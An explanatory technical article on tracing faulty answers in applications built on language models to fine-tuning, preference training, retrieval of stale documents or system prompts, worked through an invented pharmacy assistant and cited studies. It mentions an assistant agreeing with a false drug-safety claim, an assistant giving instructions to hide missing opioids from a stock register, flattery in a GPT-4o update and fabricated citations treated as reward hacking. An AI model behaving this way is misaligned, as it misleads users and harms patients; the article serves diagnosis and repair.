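# Harmful outputs in applications built on language models: tracing them to fine-tuning, preference training or outdated retrieval data

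## How applications are built on a language model, and where faults can enter

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It learns which tokens tend to follow which from a very large amount of text. Few organisations that use these models train their own. A law firm or a hospital usually adapts a model that a company such as OpenAI or Google has already trained. The organisation that adapts the model is the downstream developer, and the model before any changes is the parent model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the provider supplies the model and the computers for further training, and the downstream firm brings the data and expertise of its field. Further training turns the parent model into a tuned model. The developer can also connect the model to a library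 of documents and write standing instructions for it. Any of these changes can produce a harmful or wrong answer that the parent model would not have given, and the answer alone rarely shows which change caused it.

Take an invented example, an assistant for the staff of a chain of pharmacies. The chain rents a parent model from a provider. It trains the model on several thousand old questions to its advice line, with the replies its pharmacists wrote, then trains it again on staff ratings, and gives it a searchable collection of dosing guidance. Some months after launch, three complaints come in:

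- **Failure A.** A pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug and gets a figure from guidance that the publisher has withdrawn.
- **Failure B.** A technician writes that two medicines are safe to take together, which is false, and the assistant agrees.
- **Failure C.** An employee asks how to alter the stock register so that missing opioid tablets do not show. The parent model refuses this request. The assistant gives instructions.

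### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. For each token in a target answer, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all tokens and all examples. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

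That sum does not measure whether an answer is true or safe. If an old reply from the advice line states a dose that has since changed, the loss falls as the model learns the old dose. The sum also covers only the prompts in the dataset, so it does not directly limit how answers to other prompts may change. This is one reason to take seriously the finding in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

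Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory and computation and that many developers now use. It freezes each weight matrix W of the parent model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The tuned model then computes with W + BA instead of W. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide holds about 151 million numbers. If the thin matrices are four numbers across, B and A together hold about 98,000. In the paper's GPT-3 setup, the saved file, called an adapter, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model.

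For tracing a bad answer, the adapter's separate file matters more than the saving, because engineers can detach the adapter to get the parent model back. If they merged it into the weights for speed, they can still subtract BA, provided they kept it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by an AI company, adds that one server can hold many adapters over a single unchanged copy of the parent weights, so a developer can run the parent and tuned models side by side. The same experiments found that LoRA, with the right settings, learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, in some cases when each training update used a large batch of examples, and when the adapter covered only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens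 to one another. A small adapter is therefore no safeguard against mistakes in the training examples, because it can learn those too.

### Preference training

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and preference training uses such judgements. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on about 13,000 prompts with answers the contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that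 had no human labels, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Each step had its own dataset, and any of the three can contain a fault.

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(a) for the reward of answer a. Then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training picks the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Only differences count here: add ten points to every answer to a prompt and all the predictions stay the same. A reward of 7 means nothing until one compares it with the reward of another answer to the same prompt. The reward model also has no access to the raters' reasons. It picks up whatever their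 choices have in common, including habits they would disown if someone pointed them out.

The language model's own training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where the starting model is the one that entered this step, usually after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved. Take the answers that the tuned model gives, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model, and average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the starting model gives answer P to some prompt 10% of the time and answer Q 90% of the time, and the tuned model gives each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference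 Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If P scores one point more than Q in the example above, a β of 1 raises the probability of P from 10% to 23%, and a β of 3 raises it to 69%. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it shows that training reweights answers the starting model could already give.

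Many papers define β the other way round. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the KL term by β, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does the same, so a larger β in their formulas keeps the model closer to its starting point. A β of 0.1 in their formulas corresponds to 10 in the notation of Shapira and colleagues. Everything below uses Shapira and colleagues' notation, in which a larger β pushes the model further from its starting point. Anyone reading a training configuration should check which definition the software uses.

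Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It writes an answer's reward as 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt, and fits that expression directly to the choices. A developer who used DPO therefore has no reward model to examine afterwards, but can still compute the implied reward if both models have been kept.

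### Retrieval and the system prompt

Both kinds of training change the weights. Retrieval and the system prompt leave the weights alone and change what the model reads before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for each question and places them in the prompt. The work runs in six steps:

1. **Collect.** Someone chooses the documents and copies them in.
2. **Split.** A program cuts them into passages.
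3. **Index.** An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
4. **Rank.** For each question the system finds the nearest passages, and often a second model reorders them.
5. **Insert.** The top few passages go into the prompt.
6. **Answer.** The language model writes its reply.

An error at one step may only become visible several steps later. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind and sorted its mistakes into sixteen types by the stage that caused them. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the pipeline gave a vague reply about geography and climate. The passage with the answer said only "the country", and splitting the document had separated it from the sentence that named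 the Philippines, so the search missed it. Someone reading only the reply would probably have blamed the language model. Leung and colleagues found that several error types often occur together, because early errors cause later ones. Their classification leaves out faults in the documents themselves, and failure A may well be one of those, since a pipeline can split and rank documents correctly and still deliver withdrawn guidance.

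The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and it is one of several layers. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a stack with the provider's rules at the top, which nobody downstream can override. The developer's system prompt comes next, and any preferences that the user has saved have the lowest priority. The people who write one layer often cannot read the others. In the pharmacy, a line such as "staff are qualified professionals; answer every question directly" might explain failure C, and would be worth checking before the training data.

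### Who controls each part, and what records it leaves

| Part | Who usually controls it | Records to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Provider | Version name and release date; the provider keeps the training data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Downstream developer chooses the examples; the provider often runs the training | Example file, settings, the adapter or checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) |
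| Preference training | Whoever collects the ratings: the provider for the parent model, the developer for any later round | Compared answers and choices, instructions to raters, reward model (none with DPO), value of β |
| Retrieval | Downstream developer; outside publishers write many of the documents | Document versions and dates, the index, a log of the passages inserted for each question |
| System prompt | Downstream developer, within the provider's rules | Past versions of the text, with dates |

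These records exist only if someone decided to keep them. The log of inserted passages is the easiest to lose because the index keeps changing. The same question asked a month later may retrieve different passages, and then nobody can tell which ones the model was originally given.

Even when good records exist, no one holds all of them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that combined effects become hard to trace to any one component. Specialist firms lengthen the supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists intermediaries that sell data processing or fine-tuning as a service, and notes that their customers often see little of what happens upstream. The pharmacy chain can read its own index but not all of the provider's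 rules, while the provider has the weights but doesn't know why the index contains a withdrawn leaflet. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

### What counts as the source of a failure

A source of a failure is a part of the system that, if changed, would have prevented the failure. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1973. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the definition has to allow for chance, as Lewis's later version does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in this version, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without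 it. Suppose the assistant states the old dose in nine runs out of ten when the withdrawn guidance is in the index, and in one run out of ten when it isn't. The guidance is then a source of the error, even though the error can occur without it and doesn't always occur with it.

Without some limit on what counts as "changed", the definition is trivial, because overwriting the final answer with a correct one removes any failure. Researchers have met this problem when studying failures in AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step in the log of a failed run, redoes or predicts everything after it, and holds the step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. Several steps can pass that test. *HPFA* (2026) picks the earliest. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model judge whether a correct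 alternative was feasible at that point and, where several steps qualify, which one explains the failure most directly. These rules can select different steps. In failure A, the earliest candidate is the collection step, which let the withdrawn page in, but the most direct explanation might be the ranking step, which put that page above its replacement. For an application, a sensible limit is to replace a part only with a sound version of the same part, such as withdrawn guidance with current guidance, or the tuned model with its parent.

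A failure can have several sources, which can combine in two ways. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) works through a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest as lightning strikes a tree. Suppose first that the forest burns only if both happen. Preventing either one would save the forest, so each is a cause. Failure A would have this form if the withdrawn page were in the index and the ranking step ignored dates. Either deleting that page or ranking the newer page first would then fix the answer.

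Suppose that the match or the lightning alone is enough to start the fire. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that stopping the arsonist then does not prevent the fire, and that the match makes a difference only where lightning does not strike. In the pharmacy, the old dose might be both in the index and in the advice-line replies used for fine-tuning. The developer deletes the page, asks again, gets the same wrong figure and wrongly concludes that retrieval played no part. Either source is enough to produce the error, so only a test that changes both at once will find the cause. A failure can also build up from many small contributions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that changes in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though beneficial individually, may together have made the model flatter its users.

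The definition will usually identify more possible sources than anyone wants to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers, which then die. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, yet most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. A developer relies on similar expectations when blaming the index for failure A rather than the absence of a pharmacist checking every reply. This is a reasonable way to choose among sources, but only after applying the test. In failure B, the technician's false claim might match an out-of-date page in the index, even though preference training is the obvious source. In failure C, the instructions for altering the stock register might owe more to the system prompt than to any training example, even though fine-tuning is the obvious source.

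## Finding the stage responsible by replaying the failure

A developer can test whether a part of the system was a source of a failure by replaying the logged failure with that part changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that judging from the log alone, though quicker, cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. In failure A, for example, the log shows a withdrawn page in the prompt, but it would look the same if the model had not used the page and had reproduced the old dose from its training data.

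### Save the run, then repeat it

Everything that went into the answer has to be saved before anyone repairs anything:

- the full text the model received, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the passages in their original order
- the version and date of each document
- the exact name of the model, with any adapter or checkpoint
- the sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), the random seed and the maximum length
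- the output of any other software the model called, such as a stock database

Replaying the failure requires putting the saved passages directly into the prompt, because the index may now return different ones if the question is typed in again.

The next step is to run the saved request with nothing changed, perhaps 20 times. If the assistant gives the old dose in 6 of those runs, a single correct answer after a swap means very little, since there was a 70% chance of one anyway. If none of the runs gives the old dose, the saved record is probably missing something.

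A replay can differ from the original run because one small piece of state wasn't saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-task states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored them and let a fixed script continue. Five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original. Because replays can agree with each other and still all be wrong in the same way, they need to be checked against the original run.

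### Change one part at a time

| Swap | If the failure becomes rarer | If it stays as common |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the documents | The documents contribute | The model makes the error without them |
| Substitute current documents | The outdated text contributes, and updating the index should help | The model is not using the passages, or the new text is wrong too |
| Use an earlier checkpoint | Training after that checkpoint contributes | Earlier training, the documents or the system prompt may be enough |
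| Use the parent model | The developer's own training contributes | The parent model makes the same error when given this prompt |
| Remove the system prompt | The standing instructions contribute | The error occurs without them |

The documents and the system prompt are sensible places to start because they take minutes to change, while an old checkpoint may need its own server. A result in the right-hand column does not completely rule out a part, because a second source may be producing the error on its own.

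Each swap must change only one part. In failure C, the parent model refuses to explain how to alter the stock register. If someone tested the parent model without the chain's system prompt, the comparison changed both the model and the prompt, so fine-tuning may not have caused the failure.

### Failure A, worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. The pharmacy chain finds 200 logged dosing questions for which the search returned withdrawn guidance. It tests the parent model, the fine-tuned checkpoint and the preference-trained checkpoint on each question with no documents, with the logged documents and with current documents. These nine settings use the same system prompt and produce 1,800 answers. The table shows the share of answers in each setting that state an outdated dose.

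| Model | No documents | Logged documents | Current documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12% | 40% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 14% | 44% | 3% |
| Preference-trained | 15% | 71% | 4% |

Current guidance cuts the live system's error rate from 71% to 4%, so replacing the withdrawn pages would remove most of the problem. The pages also raise the error rate of the parent model, which the chain never trained, from 12% to 40%. Fine-tuning makes little difference in any column.

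Preference training adds 1 point without documents and 27 points with the logged ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the size of one cause's effect depends on whether the other is present. A developer who compared the checkpoints only without documents would have ruled out preference training. Perhaps the staff who rated answers preferred those that kept closely to the supplied guidance, which would make the tuned model more likely to repeat a withdrawn page. The table cannot confirm this, but the difference is a reason to examine the ratings.

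Real models show such interactions. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve checkpoints from three model families, covering the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final release. Among the trained checkpoints, an estimated 34% of answers contained a fabricated citation with a neutral prompt, and 74% did when the prompt asked for at least two citations. In the base models, the same request lowered fabrication from 9% to 1%, so its effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Adding three more checkpoints reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of these, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the trained checkpoints, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

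The rate was low in the original base models because they rarely cited anything. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo-2 base model included a citation, compared with 76% from the final version. A parent model can likewise produce few harmful outputs in a replay because it rarely attempts the task, so the pharmacy chain should count refusals and irrelevant replies separately from correct doses.

### Dividing the rise between two causes

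The error rate is 14% for the fine-tuned model without documents and 71% for the preference-trained model with the logged documents. How much of this 57-point rise is due to each change depends on which is made first. If the documents are added first, they add 30 points (14% to 44%) and preference training adds 27 (44% to 71%). If preference training comes first, it adds 1 point (14% to 15%) and the documents add 56 (15% to 71%).

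The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, takes the average over the possible orders:

documents = (30 + 56) / 2 = 43 points

preference training = (27 + 1) / 2 = 14 points

Another way to get the same answer is to start with what each adds alone, which is 30 points for the documents and 1 for preference training. The other 26 points appear only when both are present, and the rule splits them equally between the two.

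*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same rule to the steps of an AI agent, because single swaps miscount causes that interact. When a failure needs two bad steps, fixing either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Adding just one of them to a sound run causes no failure, so neither seems to matter. The pharmacy figures show a milder version of this problem. Taking the documents away from the failing system removes 56 points and undoing preference training removes 27, a total of 83, although the actual rise was 57. Adding each cause separately to the healthy system produces increases that total only 31. Shah tested the method on a simulated run in which two steps had to fail together. It gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing, against a true total of 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic in a toy case but is little evidence of how well the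 method works on a real application.

The division does not settle who is to blame. Splitting the shared 26 points equally is a convention, not a finding about the pharmacy. The result also depends on the starting point. Measured from the fine-tuned model with *current* documents (3%), the rise is 68 points, and the division assigns 54 to the documents and still 14 to preference training. The shares do not predict how much a repair will help. Using current documents lowers the error rate to 4%, while going back to the fine-tuned checkpoint leaves it at 44%. And the chain may have wanted a model that follows its guidance closely, in which case the fault lies with whoever should have removed the withdrawn page.

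### How many prompts are enough

With n independent prompts and a true failure rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 50% and 200 prompts, this is about 3.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. The difference between two separately sampled rates has a larger standard error than either rate. The 27-point effect of preference training with the logged documents would have a standard error of 4.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 1-point effect without documents would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the test detected no effect.

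Asking every model the same 200 questions improves on this. Some questions are hard for all the models, and a paired comparison cancels that shared difficulty by looking at each question's change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general practice, and gives the reason in terms of variance, the square of the standard error:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

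The covariance is large when the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose that preference training changes 58 of the 200 answers from acceptable to outdated and 4 from outdated to acceptable. The net change is still 27 points, but its standard error falls from 4.8 to 3.4 points, and an unpaired test would need about twice as many prompts to match that. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the checkpoints agree on nearly every question. If they differ on only 6 answers without documents, 4 in one direction and 2 in the other, the standard error is 1.2 points instead of 3.5, and an unpaired test would need about eight times as many prompts to match it.

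None of this works if the 200 prompts are really 20 questions in ten wordings each, because a model that answers one wording wrongly tends to answer its paraphrases wrongly too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of single wordings. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Its method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The pharmacy chain could do the same by running one cell of the table twice. If the two runs differ by 10 points, something is wrong with the measurement, and a 10-point difference between checkpoints is not evidence that the model changed.

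### How a replay can mislead

A hosted model may have changed since the failure. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent OpenAI the same request 69,600 times over two months under six model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even the names with a fixed date, which developers treat as frozen versions, returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A developer therefore cannot tell from the name whether the system is the same, although a new code may reflect different hardware or software with the same weights and does not prove that the model behaved differently. OpenAI has deprecated the code. Some providers return the probabilities of the tokens the model considered, and tracking those on a fixed prompt is a sensitive alternative. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025)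 reports detecting changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

A hosted model's answers also vary between identical requests when nothing has been updated. According to Shah, this happens even at temperature 0, because the provider processes requests in batches and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. In a small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 of 34 did. A developer using a hosted model can therefore only compare failure rates. It helps to run all nine cells in the same period and in mixed order, so that any change at the provider affects them equally.

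Missing checkpoints leave gaps in the table. If the chain had kept only the parent and final models, it could see that training as a whole raised the error rate with the logged documents from 40% to 71%, but not which round did. Retraining the missing checkpoint from the saved examples only partly solves this, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variation in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

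A full set of checkpoints shows when a fault appeared, which may not be where it began. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed in the last stretch of their original training data and behaved similarly after supervised fine-tuning. After the same DPO training, the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell by 11.7 points in one version and by 8.4 points in the other, which had seen safety data. A checkpoint comparison would attribute both drops to DPO. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits learned in supervised fine-tuning grew or shrank unpredictably through later stages but generally did not disappear, so preference training can also make an older fault more noticeable.

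Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes every later stage along with the suspect one. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a stage's effect as how the final model would differ if only that stage's updates had not happened. Its method estimates this without retraining, by calculating how each update in the stage carried through the later updates and altered the final answer. The method identified stages that introduced misleading shortcuts in image classification and toxic text detection. It relies on an approximation and on a detailed record of training, which a developer who fine-tunes through a provider's service is unlikely to have.

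Removing documents also shortens the prompt and leaves an instruction such as "answer from the passages below" with nothing to refer to. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list placebo text of the same length among the controls for such tests. For the pharmacy, that could mean replacing the withdrawn page with equally long guidance on an unrelated drug. If the outdated dose then becomes as rare as it does with no documents, the shorter prompt did not cause the drop. Naboulsi used a similar control for answer length, since a request for citations may simply produce longer answers, which leave more room for invention. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave a fabrication rate of 45%, compared with 74% for the request for citations.

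Someone also has to decide which of the 1,800 answers are outdated. For a dose, a program that looks for the old figure may do most of the work, and Shah prefers fixed rules of this kind wherever they are possible. Many developers use a second language model as a judge, and its errors distort the table in a predictable way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation, which for this case reads

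measured rate = true rate × c + (1 − true rate) × f

where c is the share of outdated answers that the judge catches and f is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. With c at 90% and f at 10%, a true rate of 4% comes out as 13%, and a true rate of 71% as 67%. The effect of the documents shrinks from 67 points to 54. Solving the equation for the true rate corrects this, provided that c and f are the same for every model under comparison. They may not be. On biology questions, Fiedler found that judges were much better at marking one model's answers than another's, and a correction that ignored this pointed confidently to the wrong model as the more accurate. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each cell by hand.

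That sample needs to include enough failures. Naboulsi's judging system agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 citations, but 88% of the 50 were real, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 88%. On 150 citations with more fabrications among them, accuracy was 72%. Partway through the work, the share of citations the judge marked as fabricated also rose from 37% to 49% and never fell back, although the mix of material had stayed the same. If the pharmacy chain had judged its parent model's answers first and its preference-trained model's last, a shift like that could have looked like an effect of training.

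### How accurately other methods find the faulty component

Replaying nine cells takes work, and several studies have tested quicker ways of finding the component at fault. Counts of past errors by component offer a starting guess at best. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 errors from one retrieval system and attributed 32.5% to retrieval, 31.0% to the language model's answer and 36.5% to the logic connecting the parts. These shares are so close that they hardly help identify the cause of a particular failure.

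Asking a language model to read the log and identify what caused the failure works poorly when there are many steps. Shah cites a best result of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that made a group of AI agents fail. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, as HPFA does, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its judge reasons about the correction from the log without running it.

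In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested both approaches on retrieval systems that search several times before answering. They changed one fact in the results of a chosen search and let the system continue. In 51 failures that began at the second search, a language model reading the log identified the right search 49% of the time. Repairing one search at a time while holding the others fixed found it 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Repairing a search and letting the system redo everything after it found the right search only 14% of the time. This is probably because the method tried the first search first, and redoing the run from there also replaced the damaged second search, so the method wrongly identified the first search as the source. Shah's method avoids this by choosing the latest step at which a fresh attempt still changes the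 outcome.

Those percentages make the methods look better than they are, because each method had the correct answer to compare with. They also leave out the roughly 70% of runs in which the system answered correctly despite a fault in the first or second search. Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run a control in which they resumed a run without adding a fault, so some of the failures may have happened by chance.

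A developer can also prepare for tracing before training begins. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models in two stages on five datasets and taught them to name the dataset behind an answer whenever the prompt contained a special marker. The models named the right one about 96% of the time. A much smaller model, fine-tuned only to sort answers by dataset, scored about 98%, which suggests that the five datasets were easy to tell apart. A pharmacy whose old and new advice-line replies look alike would face a harder problem. The test also measured only which dataset a question resembled, not whether removing that dataset would have changed the answer.

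A better way to test a tracing method on a given application is to plant a fault. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run and was kept only if the outcome changed, so the error that caused the failure is known in advance. The pharmacy chain could do the same on a small scale by adding a withdrawn page to a test copy of its index and checking whether its replay procedure identifies the documents as the cause.

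## How outdated documents turn correct answers wrong

The pharmacy assistant may state a drug's current maximum dose when its prompt contains no documents, but repeat the old dose when the prompt includes the withdrawn page. That page is a stale document, meaning a genuine document that was once correct but no longer applies. Because the page is genuine, a check for malicious text would not flag it.

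### When the document and the model disagree

A model with retrieval can draw a fact from its weights, which reflect its training data, or from the passages in its prompt. It computes the probability of each possible next token from the weights and the prompt together, with no separate step to compare the two sources. If a passage gives the maximum dose as eight tablets, "eight" becomes more likely, even if "six" would have been the most likely word without the passage.

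A model should often follow a retrieved document over what it learned in training, because advice changes after training ends. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked twelve models about medical recommendations that had since been reversed. The models scored between 88% and 100% on reversals that were years old and between 61% and 90% on recent ones, although the recent questions may also have been harder. Developers add retrieval to correct such errors. In this test, six open models that were given the current recommendation and told to follow it corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong, and none of their correct answers became wrong.

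The same tendency to follow the document causes errors when the document is outdated. Earlier experiments, many using altered or invented passages, found that models often drop a correct answer when the prompt contradicts it. It is unclear how much of this comes from the later stages of training. Ahmed and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but the difference for Qwen could have been due to chance, and the difference for Llama changed direction depending on the question set.

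### How often a stale document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals from official sources that carry dates: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each item has a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short text supporting each answer. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' readings of the law for four decades.

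The main measure is the flip rate, which the paper calls the poisoning rate:

flip rate = (questions answered correctly without documents but wrongly with the stale one) / (all questions answered correctly without documents)

The flip rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly without documents. In the invented pharmacy figures, the parent model gave an outdated dose for 24 of 200 questions without documents and for 80 with the logged pages. If all its other answers were correct and the first 24 stayed wrong, the pages turned 56 of 176 correct answers wrong, a flip rate of 32%. The error rate with the pages is higher, at 40%, because it includes the 24 questions that the model also got wrong without them.

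The most detailed comparison tested two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on about 50 medical questions. With a neutral prompt, which gave the old recommendation and its year but no advice about using it, the flip rate was 30% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised the rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

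Many developers write a similar line into their prompts to stop a model from inventing things. Without the instruction, a heading that called the passages "most current" raised Qwen's flip rate from 37% to 61%, while Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%, which could be chance. A template that describes every retrieved passage as current may cause errors by itself.

The next table gives flip rates for larger and smaller models with both the "most current" heading and the instruction to follow the document.

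| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Each cell covers 37 to 75 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. Larger models don't appear to be generally safer, and in medicine they switched from correct to wrong answers more often than the small ones.

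Outdated documents also misled OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, despite its greater knowledge. Without documents, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Adding one outdated document made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong. The effect was smaller in other fields, with 12 of 46 correct answers becoming wrong in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

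### Why a date on the document is not enough

A stale document and a current one differ both in what they recommend and in whether they still apply. To separate these two differences, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals of advice, each with a clear date on which the old advice stopped applying. They showed each model the same old text twice and changed only the date on which it was supposed to be answering, using one date before the old advice expired and one after. The model chose between the old and current answers, and should have switched to the current one for the later date.

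The score is the share of old answers the model gives while the document is valid minus the share it gives after the document has lapsed. A model that always gives the old answer before the lapse and never after it scores 1. A model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary stated in a sentence | Boundary stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
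| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 items and Llama-70B on 7. When a sentence stated the boundary, those counts rose to 50 and 47.

The models scored poorly with dates alone partly because they lacked information. A guideline from 2019 may still be good advice in 2026, and its date doesn't show whether it is. Unless a model's training data covered the change, it has no way to choose correctly. Stating the boundary supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models could do and the small ones often could not. This suggests that, for failure A, the date the publisher withdrew the guidance would help the assistant more than the publication date.

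Recognising that a document is out of date also does not seem to be enough to keep a model from answering wrongly. Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions whose documents it had labelled superseded. Qwen labelled most outdated recommendations uncertain, and it gave wrong answers on 36 of the 49 it had flagged. A developer who asks the model to check its sources before answering may therefore get wrong answers even when the model correctly warns that a source is outdated.

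### Swapping the model's internal state

The researchers also tested where the date takes effect inside the two large models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the internal state at that position. They ran two prompts that differed only in the evaluation date, then copied the state at the date's position from the run where the document was valid into the run where it had lapsed. The method is the same as in the replays described earlier, except that they swapped part of the network's state instead of a document.

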